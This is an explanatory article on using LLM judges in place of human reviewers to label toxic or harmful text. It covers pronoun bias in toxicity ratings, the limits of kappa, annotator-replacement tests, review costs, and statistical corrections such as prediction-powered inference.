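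More teams will soon depend on LLM judges because Perspective API closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool, and a change in its own mission.

Some of the data will remain available after Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a public competition built on about two million comments from Civil Comments, the collection that Xenos and colleagues used to study context. Others can train classifiers on such data, but their scores won't be interchangeable with Perspective's. A team that has tracked Perspective scores for years should score one sample with both Perspective and its replacement while Perspective is still running. Otherwise it won't know whether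 a jump in scores in January comes from the text or from the change of tool.

### Why "you" looks toxic to a language model

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested LLMs in place of human reviewers. It used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, each rated by several people, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, answered the same question as the raters. The table shows how often it and other labellers flagged comments that the crowd considered harmless, by how many times the comment used "you", "your" or a similar word.

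| Labeller | No such word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, a classifier | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but did not flag the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Haiku and Sonnet flag far more comments in general, which explains part of the contrast in the table. But when Yue and Vance limited seven language models to the number of comments the crowd flagged, each model still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

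The researchers edited comments to test whether the word "you" itself led to flags, since comments full of "you" might simply be ruder. In one sample, they changed "you" to "they" in replies that came from deep in a thread and that fewer than a fifth of raters had called toxic. The share Haiku flagged fell from 28.4 to 19.5 per cent. When they changed "they" to "you" in similar replies that had no "you", the share rose from 9.8 to 14.6 per cent, so the pronoun itself was causing some of the flags.

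The pattern was just as strong among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong. Haiku flagged 8.3 per cent of these comments when they had no second-person words and 42.9 per cent when they had four or more. This counts against another possible explanation, that Haiku detects subtle hostility the crowd missed.

People say "you" more often when they reply to each other. Among the harmless comments, 23 per cent of those that opened a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61 per cent of those six or more replies down. The crowd's votes showed toxicity falling slightly, by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, while Haiku's flags on the same comments showed it rising by 0.93 points. A researcher who relied on Haiku would wrongly conclude that online discussions get nastier as they go on. Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample removed two-thirds of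 the false rise.

### Context and instructions did not cure it

The crowd had judged each comment by itself. Showing Haiku the parent comment as well made the distortion worse, although this context might have helped an LLM interpret "you" as only part of a reply. Among replies, Haiku's error in the trend grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

Xenos and colleagues' raters judged 9,903 replies with the parent visible and called only 1.2 per cent toxic, a share that fell slightly with depth. Haiku's ratings, made with the same parents visible, showed a rise of 1.92 points per level. The pronoun explains less of the error in this case. When Yue and Vance removed "you" from both the reply and its parent, only a quarter of the false rise disappeared, so something else in exchanges where people address each other also affected Haiku's ratings.

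Instructions didn't help either, which suggests that a better prompt may not fix a biased judge. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the distortion by 0.26 points per level, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83.

Asking a more specific question reduced the bias. On four collections of forum posts, when the question was about toxicity, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 11 to 28 points more often than other harmless comments. The gap was 3 to 8 points when the question was about each collection's own subject, such as hate speech or personal attacks. In conversations between people and chatbots, there was almost no gap under the toxicity question.

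Ana's story doesn't address anyone as "you", so this bias would hardly affect it. A similar error could arise with any word that is more common in text about one group. If an LLM judge rates text as more harmful because it contains "wheelchair" or "blind", as Haiku does with "you", it will overestimate the harm in stories about disabled people that use those words.

### How a decent kappa can hide a wrong conclusion

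A careful team would compare its automated judge with human labels before using it. In Yue and Vance's study, that check would have raised doubts, because the language models' kappas ran from 0.10 to 0.33, below a single rater's 0.43. But a higher kappa didn't make a model safer to use. When Haiku and Google's Gemma 3 each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with people better (0.31 against 0.26). Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed it falling, as the crowd's did.

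Kappa counts how many mistakes a judge makes and ignores where they fall. An invented example shows the consequence for a study of stereotypes. A team has 1,000 passages about disabled characters and 1,000 about other characters, and exactly 10 per cent of each set is harmful. If h is the share of harmful passages in a set, then:

share flagged = h × (share of harmful passages caught) + (1 − h) × (share of harmless passages flagged)

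Two judges each catch 80 per cent of the harmful passages and raise 144 false alarms. Judge 1 spreads its false alarms evenly, while Judge 2 raises most of them on passages about disabled characters.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, disabled characters | 72 | 117 |
| False alarms, other characters | 72 | 27 |
| Share flagged, disabled characters | 15.2% | 19.7% |
| Share flagged, other characters | 15.2% | 10.7% |
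| Kappa with reviewers | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Judge 2 makes the model look almost twice as harmful to disabled people as to others, although the true rates are equal. Its kappa is the same as Judge 1's, and a larger validation sample wouldn't distinguish the two. Even very high agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate trend. Yue and Vance calculate that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

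The remedy is to check the automated judge's mistakes separately in each set that the team wants to compare. In the example, the team would take the passages that reviewers considered harmless and calculate how often the judge flagged them in each set. For Judge 2, the rate would be 13 per cent in stories about disabled characters and 3 per cent in the others, so the team would know that it couldn't trust the comparison. The team can also use human labels to correct the totals statistically, provided the labels cover both sets.

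### Old words in Dutch newspapers

Some evidence that an automated judge may react to words for a group comes from ConConCor, a collection of old Dutch newspaper excerpts in which specialists and lay people judged sensitive words. In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink gave 2,090 of these excerpts to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and asked whether the marked word was contentious by current standards.

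The models' agreement with people, measured by alpha, averaged 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Llama over eight prompts. The best prompt, which was in English and asked for a reason, raised this to 0.53 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Lay people had an alpha of 0.51 with each other, and specialists 0.58. With the best prompt, then, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as lay people agreed with each other, at least after the researchers had removed the least reliable annotators. Llama's alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 depending on the prompt's wording.

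On the 1,254 excerpts where reviewers were unanimous, GPT-4o matched 99 per cent of the specialists' labels and 92 per cent of the lay reviewers' labels. Zhao and colleagues describe this as approaching expert reliability on clear cases. The lay figure deserves as much attention as the specialist one, because specialists reviewed far fewer excerpts.

Most of the errors were false alarms. With the best prompt, GPT-4o found about three-quarters of the uses that the majority thought contentious, but more than a third of its flags were on words that the majority accepted. The models flagged "primitive" where it described the condition of a plantation, and "headhunter" where it was the name of a knife. They also flagged outdated names for Indigenous peoples more often than people did. In these cases the models seem to have relied too much on the word's reputation and too little on how it was used.

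The models flagged figurative language and words that had changed meaning less often than people did. For example, people saw harm in one writer's use of "Lilliputian" as a metaphor for a small institution, but GPT-4o did not. Some of these apparent misses may be human errors. In the old newspapers, "marron" sometimes meant only "brown" and "homo" sometimes meant "human". People may have flagged such uses more often than the models did because they didn't know the older meanings. A historian of the Dutch language could settle that question, and might agree with the models.

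### Testing whether a model can replace a reviewer

If individual reviewers don't meet the standard of agreeing with the majority, it is fairer to test whether a model does as well as one more reviewer would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a procedure that leaves out one reviewer at a time and checks whether the LLM matches the remaining reviewers about as well as the missing reviewer did, with a small allowance because the LLM costs less. If the LLM passes this comparison against at least half of the reviewers, the team may use it in place of a reviewer.

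The procedure requires the same people to judge every item, which large projects rarely manage. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. For each item, their test draws three human answers at random and calculates the panel's alpha across all items. It then swaps one answer in each set of three for the LLM's and calculates alpha again. The model passes if:

α(mixed) − α(human) + 0.1 × (1 − α(human)) > 0

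The left-hand side must be above zero in at least 95 per cent of repeated random samples. If the human panel's alpha is 0.40, the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed panel's alpha must be reliably above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues applied this to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 per cent), and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Results depended mainly on the task. With the standard prompt, every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a large hate speech dataset. On DICES-350, in which people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, 10 of 11 models lowered the panel's agreement.

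An automated judge can pass the test while ignoring a minority of reviewers. In a simulation where a larger and a smaller group of annotators held different views, models that followed the larger group often passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely did. If nine of 12 reviewers find Ana's passage uplifting and three disabled women object, a judge that always sides with the nine has a good chance of passing. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three people from each group for every passage.

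The test also requires some agreement among the people whose judgements it uses. A model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The equity experts who looked for bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers had an alpha of 0.12, so a passing result would mean little for that kind of review.

### What automation does well

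In 49 of the 71 passing cases, the panel agreed more after the swap. An LLM that raises agreement may be matching the shared standard more reliably than a typical person does. Other comparisons support this possibility. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2026) found only moderate agreement between models and people on tasks such as marking propaganda techniques, but the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers did. GPT-4o also applied the community rubric for guide canes more accurately than a human rater did.

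Consistency is another advantage of automated scoring. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label 60,668 comments a second time, only 2.4 per cent of its flags changed, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.93. Software doesn't tire, and if each passage is submitted separately, the previous one can't affect its score. Software can also score all the text, which helps when harm is rare, because a random sample small enough for people to read may contain almost none of it.

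Automated scores can be useful for some purposes even when they are wrong about individual passages. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) found that LLMs differed from people on individual items of hate speech but still ranked classifiers in much the same order as people did. In StereoTales, models' and people's ratings had a correlation of 0.62, so the models' ratings would likewise be more useful for deciding which patterns to review first than for deciding which are harmful.

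If an automated judge is consistently wrong, repeating the task doesn't remove the error. Different people tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a panel. Zhao and colleagues ran their models several times on each excerpt with settings that allowed the answers to vary. The models nearly always gave the same answer, whereas people's verdicts had ranged from full agreement to an even split. Twelve runs of one judge on Ana's passage would probably return 12 identical verdicts, which wouldn't show how many of 12 readers would object.

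## What review costs and how to share the work with automated scores

A team can estimate the cost of human review before it hires anyone:

reading cost = passages × reviewers per passage × hours per judgement × hourly pay

Suppose five reviewers judge each of 300 passages, a judgement takes three minutes, and reviewers earn $60 an hour. The 1,500 judgements would take 75 hours and cost $4,500, or $3 each.

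The team also has to pay for recruitment, training and discussion. The table compares five reviewers who each read all 300 passages with 15 who each read 100. The assumed costs for both groups are $100 to recruit each reviewer, plus pay for an hour of briefing and practice and an hour and a half of discussion.

| Item | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Recruitment | $500 | $1,500 |
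| Briefing and practice | $300 | $900 |
| Discussion | $450 | $1,350 |
| Total | $5,750 | $8,250 |

The larger panel costs 43 per cent more for the same number of judgements, but its result depends less on who happened to join. Neither total covers the staff who write the rubric, run the sessions and analyse the answers.

Most teams will have to pay for review more than once, because each new version of a model needs a new review. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts assessed how LLMs handle executives' decisions, warns that updating such assessments gets harder over time as an organisation loses access to the original experts. Reviewing four versions a year with the larger panel would cost $33,000. When the panel changes, new members should also judge some old passages, so that the team can tell a change in the panel from a change in the model.

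### What published studies spent

Three minutes is longer than most published times. The StereoTales raters took about 19 seconds per pairing, unaided crowdworkers labelling conversations about vaccines took 54 seconds per excerpt, and the health equity experts who rated medical answers took just over a minute per item. But the short rubric for Ana's passage has four questions and asks reviewers to mark the words each answer is based on. The equity experts' pace is also a poor basis for planning, since fatigue may have caused some of their mistakes.

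Specialists may tire of reviewing before the budget runs out. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team paid 18 teaching specialists by the hour to write model replies, and collected just over 130 dialogues. It then asked specialists to rate the chatbot's answers. They had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and justify every rating. This was so tedious that the developers took over the rating.

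Community review can also be hard on the people who do it. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, built a test for antisemitism from a survey of 203 Jewish people. Somebody, ideally a member of the community, had to read the written answers and extract each stereotype. They describe this work as slow, distressing and often too expensive for unfunded groups unless people do it for free. They tried using GPT-3.5 for it and found the quality unacceptable. Newer models would probably do better, and a team could test one on answers that people have already processed. *Who and What?* raises a similar concern about fairness, since requiring many judgements per item could shut out research groups with little money.

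LLM judges are much cheaper than human reviewers. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each, so a human judgement at $3 costs 75 times as much. Prices vary with the model and the length of the text, and they can still affect which judges researchers use. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what LLM judges need to see, stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a fourth judge because of its cost.

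### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose an LLM judge flags 2,200 of 10,000 passages, or 22 per cent. Reviewers then read a random 500 without seeing the flags.

| | Judge: flagged | Judge: not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Reviewers: harmless | 70 | 380 | 450 |
| Total | 115 | 385 | 500 |

The next table uses these results to compare ways of dividing the work, assuming one reviewer per passage, $3 per human judgement and 4 cents per automated one.

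| Arrangement | Cost | Errors left uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | $30,000 | The reviewers' own mistakes |
| Software screens, and people read what it flags | $7,000 | About 100 harmful passages that the software didn't flag, and the reviewers' mistakes |
| People write the rubric, and software applies it | $940 | About 1,300 false alarms and 100 misses, plus any harm the rubric omits |
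| People check a random sample and correct the total | $1,900 | Wrong verdicts on single passages, and the reviewers' mistakes |

Screening suits a team that has to act on particular passages. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested a version in which an LLM labels everything, then checks its own labels and sends the most doubtful ones to people. If 80 per cent of the labels are right, people would ideally need to check only the other 20 per cent. In practice the LLM missed some of its errors, which slightly reduced the performance of software trained on the labels. Adding 10 per cent to the human budget nearly eliminated that loss on four of six datasets. The extra budget might help less with polite stereotypes, because an LLM that confidently labels Ana's story a compliment will not list it as doubtful. Some of the extra reading should therefore go to passages chosen at random.

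The $940 for the rubric pays for nine hours of specialists' time and the automated scoring. The nine hours are based on Szymanski and colleagues, who held three 90-minute workshops with two paid specialists in each. The developers drafted the criteria for an LLM judge, and the specialists revised them after comparing the judge's scores with their own opinions. But nobody could rerun the judge during a workshop to see whether new wording changed its scores, and most of the edits were small. A team that copies this approach should rerun the judge after each edit and keep checking the results, since GPT-4o was usually too lenient when it applied the community rubrics for images.

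A random sample shows how often the judge is wrong, so it is useful even to a team that relies mainly on screening or a rubric. *LUCID* (2026), which grades the steps in LLMs' reasoning, first uses expert labels to identify the judge's bias and has the judge grade again with that information. It then uses the labels to correct the remaining error statistically.

### Correcting the total

The judge's figure of 22 per cent is more than twice the reviewers' 10 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this bias with an extreme case in which no passages are harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless passages will still report that about 30 per cent are harmful. Running the judge on more text makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

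Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the bias with a method that they trace to survey sampling. Let f be 1 if the judge flags a passage and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if reviewers call the passage harmful and 0 if they don't. For any set of passages:

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The team knows the average of f for all 10,000 passages. It can estimate the average of (Y − f), which is the judge's error with the sign reversed, from the random sample. There the reviewers' rate is 10 per cent and the judge's is 23, a difference of −13 points:

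estimate = 22 − 13 = 9.0 per cent

This removes the bias but adds noise. In the sample, Y − f is +1 for five passages, −1 for 70 and 0 for the other 425, so:

variance of (Y − f) = 75/500 − 0.13² = 0.133

standard error = √(0.133/500) = 1.6 percentage points

If we use only the reviewers' answers, the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and the standard error is 1.3 points. The full correction is therefore less precise than ignoring the judge, mainly because of the judge's 70 false alarms.

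Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = reviewers' rate + λ × (judge's rate in all the text − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The standard error is smallest when:

λ = covariance of Y and f / variance of f = (0.09 − 0.10 × 0.23) / (0.23 × 0.77) = 0.38

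estimate = 10 + 0.38 × (22 − 23) = 9.6 per cent

The *PPI++* formula compares the sample with the other 9,500 passages instead of all 10,000. That gives a weight of 0.36 and the same estimate.

The weight here is the difference between the share of flagged passages in which reviewers found harm, 39 per cent (45 of 115), and the share of other passages, 1.3 per cent (5 of 385). That difference is 38 points. By chance, 23 per cent of the sample was flagged, compared with 22 per cent of all passages. The reviewers' estimate of 10 per cent is therefore probably a little high, and the correction lowers it by 0.38 points.

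| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 10.0% | 1.3 | 7.4 to 12.6% |
| Full correction | 9.0% | 1.6 | 5.8 to 12.2% |
| Weighted correction | 9.6% | 1.1 | 7.4 to 11.9% |

### Correcting passage by passage

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, makes a similar correction by giving each passage an adjusted score:

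adjusted score = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the reviewers' verdict and g is a prediction of it. R is 1 if reviewers read the passage and 0 if they didn't, and π is the chance that the passage was sampled for review, so R/π averages 1. The two g terms therefore cancel on average and leave Y, however bad the prediction is.

In the example, π is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so R/π is 20 for every passage that reviewers read. If g is simply the judge's flag, an unread passage keeps its score of 0 or 1. A false alarm in the sample scores 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and a miss scores 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. The total is:

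2,200 − (70 × 20) + (5 × 20) = 900

That is 9.0 per cent of 10,000, the same as the full correction. In the actual method, g comes from a statistical model trained on the passages that reviewers read, and this model replaces the weight. The method trains the model on one part of the sample and uses it to score another, so that it doesn't predict labels it was trained on.

A team can read a larger share of the flagged text than of the rest, as long as it knows every passage's chance of selection. None of those chances can be zero, so a team that reads only flagged text can't use this correction.

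An older formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how to apply it to LLM judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity (the share of harmless passages it leaves alone):

estimate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 45/50 and specificity is 380/450. The estimate is 8.7 per cent, with a standard error of just over 2 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula can magnify errors, especially when a team measures sensitivity and specificity on one model's output and applies them to another's. Suppose the team measured the 84 per cent specificity on an old model's stories, but specificity on the new model's stories is 80 per cent. The true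 share of harmful passages would be 2.9 per cent, about a third of the estimate.

### When the correction is worth the money

By a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), automated scores reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the scores and the labels. In the example that square is 0.28, so the team needs 28 per cent fewer labels for the same precision. Its 500 labels give the same precision as about 696 labels without the judge, or 39 per cent more.

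Without the automated judge, the extra 196 labels would cost $588 at $3 each. Scoring 10,000 passages costs $400 at 4 cents each, so the judge saves only $188 with one reviewer per passage. With five reviewers, each verdict costs $15 and the same labels would cost about $2,900, so the judge saves about $2,500.

The saving nearly disappears when harm is rare. If only 1 per cent of passages were harmful and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity, the squared correlation would be 0.04. Scoring would still cost $400 but would add the equivalent of only 21 labels, worth $63. A team can do this calculation after a small pilot, before paying to score every passage.

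Egami and colleagues' tests also show that a weak model adds little to expert labels. They used 100 expert labels for each task and an LLM from 2023. On toxicity, where the LLM was right 57 per cent of the time, its raw estimates were off by 35 percentage points. The correction removed the bias, but the typical error was still 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On misinformation, where the LLM was right 78 per cent of the time, the typical error fell from 5.0 points to 4.3.

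More complex analyses need larger samples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to study how several features of a text relate to its label. The corrections were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. With more, both methods usually beat expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

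*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5 to 10 per cent of a collection, but the number of labels matters more than the percentage. Five per cent of 1,000 passages is only 50, while 5 per cent of a million is 50,000, far more than most teams need.

To compare two models, a team should give both the same prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* and found that judging the systems on different inputs raised the variance of the corrected comparison by 11 to 167 per cent, depending on the dataset. How much human review an automated judge saves depends on how well it tracks the difference between the two models' outputs, so a judge that scores both too low by the same amount can still help. With small samples, the standard test can too often report a difference where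 none exists. Gao and colleagues offer a safer alternative, a permutation test that compares the observed difference with those that arise when the two systems' labels are swapped at random.

A corrected comparison can also miss real differences. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 LLMs. Analyses that used 100 human labels alone found a non-existent effect about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for analyses that mixed human and LLM labels without correction. Corrections reduced these false positives but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected analysis that finds no difference between stories about disabled people and other stories is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

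Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher who chose among models and prompts could produce a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect. The team should therefore choose its judge model and prompt before it sees the comparison.

### What the correction leaves wrong

The correction applies to totals, so it can't show whether any one passage is harmful. If the judge flags Ana's passage and nobody reads it, the team knows that reviewers would find harm in about 39 per cent of flagged passages, but not whether hers is one of them. An adjusted score of −19 doesn't help, because it makes sense only as part of a sum. Egami and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit projects that need a decision on each document. Somebody therefore has to read Ana's story before the team decides to delete or rewrite it.

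The correction also depends on the reviewers being right. Suppose 25 of the 70 "false alarms" are patronising stories the reviewers mistook for compliments. The true rate in the sample is then 15 per cent, but the weighted estimate is still 9.6 per cent because the calculation counts the judge's 25 correct flags as mistakes. The interval excludes 15 per cent, and having the same people read more stories would only narrow it around the wrong figure.

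For $225, community reviewers could reread all 75 passages on which the judge and the panel disagreed. They should also read some of the 380 that neither objected to.

### Spending the next hour

Another hour of reading costs $60 and, at three minutes a judgement, produces 20 judgements. That is enough for a panel of five reviewers to judge four more passages, or for one more reviewer to judge 20 passages that the panel has already read. The team could also spend the hour rewriting a question.

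A review team should start with the rubric if reviewers' written reasons show that they understood a question differently. One unclear criterion for guide canes divided two people on six of 50 images. At that rate, one unclear question would divide reviewers on 36 of 300 passages, whereas an hour of reading would add only four. The best time to fix the wording is after the practice passages, since changing it later means asking the question again.

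Adding reviewers won't fix an unclear question. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people marking objects in images. Agreement rose steeply with the first few people and levelled off after six to eight. When two groups of similar size followed different conventions, agreement stayed low even with more people. If reviewers' reasons show that they understand the question and still disagree, more work on the rubric is unlikely to help.

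With a clear rubric, the team can decide whether to review more passages or assign more reviewers to each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections labelled for emotion to test how well a few people's labels predict the rest of a panel's. The first label on an item improved the predictions about three times as much as the second. With a fixed budget, labelling more items beat collecting more labels per item in all 15 comparisons, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14.

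More reviewers per text are worth paying for when the spread of opinion matters. In one of Pandita and colleagues' simulations, which used ratings of chatbot safety, detecting a flawed model by comparing majority verdicts took 5,000 ratings, at 40 per conversation, while comparing the full spread of answers took 1,000, at 100 per conversation.

The team should therefore add passages if it wants to learn how often the model writes endings like Ana's. If it wants to learn how many disabled readers object to Ana's own ending, it should use the same hour to show that passage to 20 more of them.
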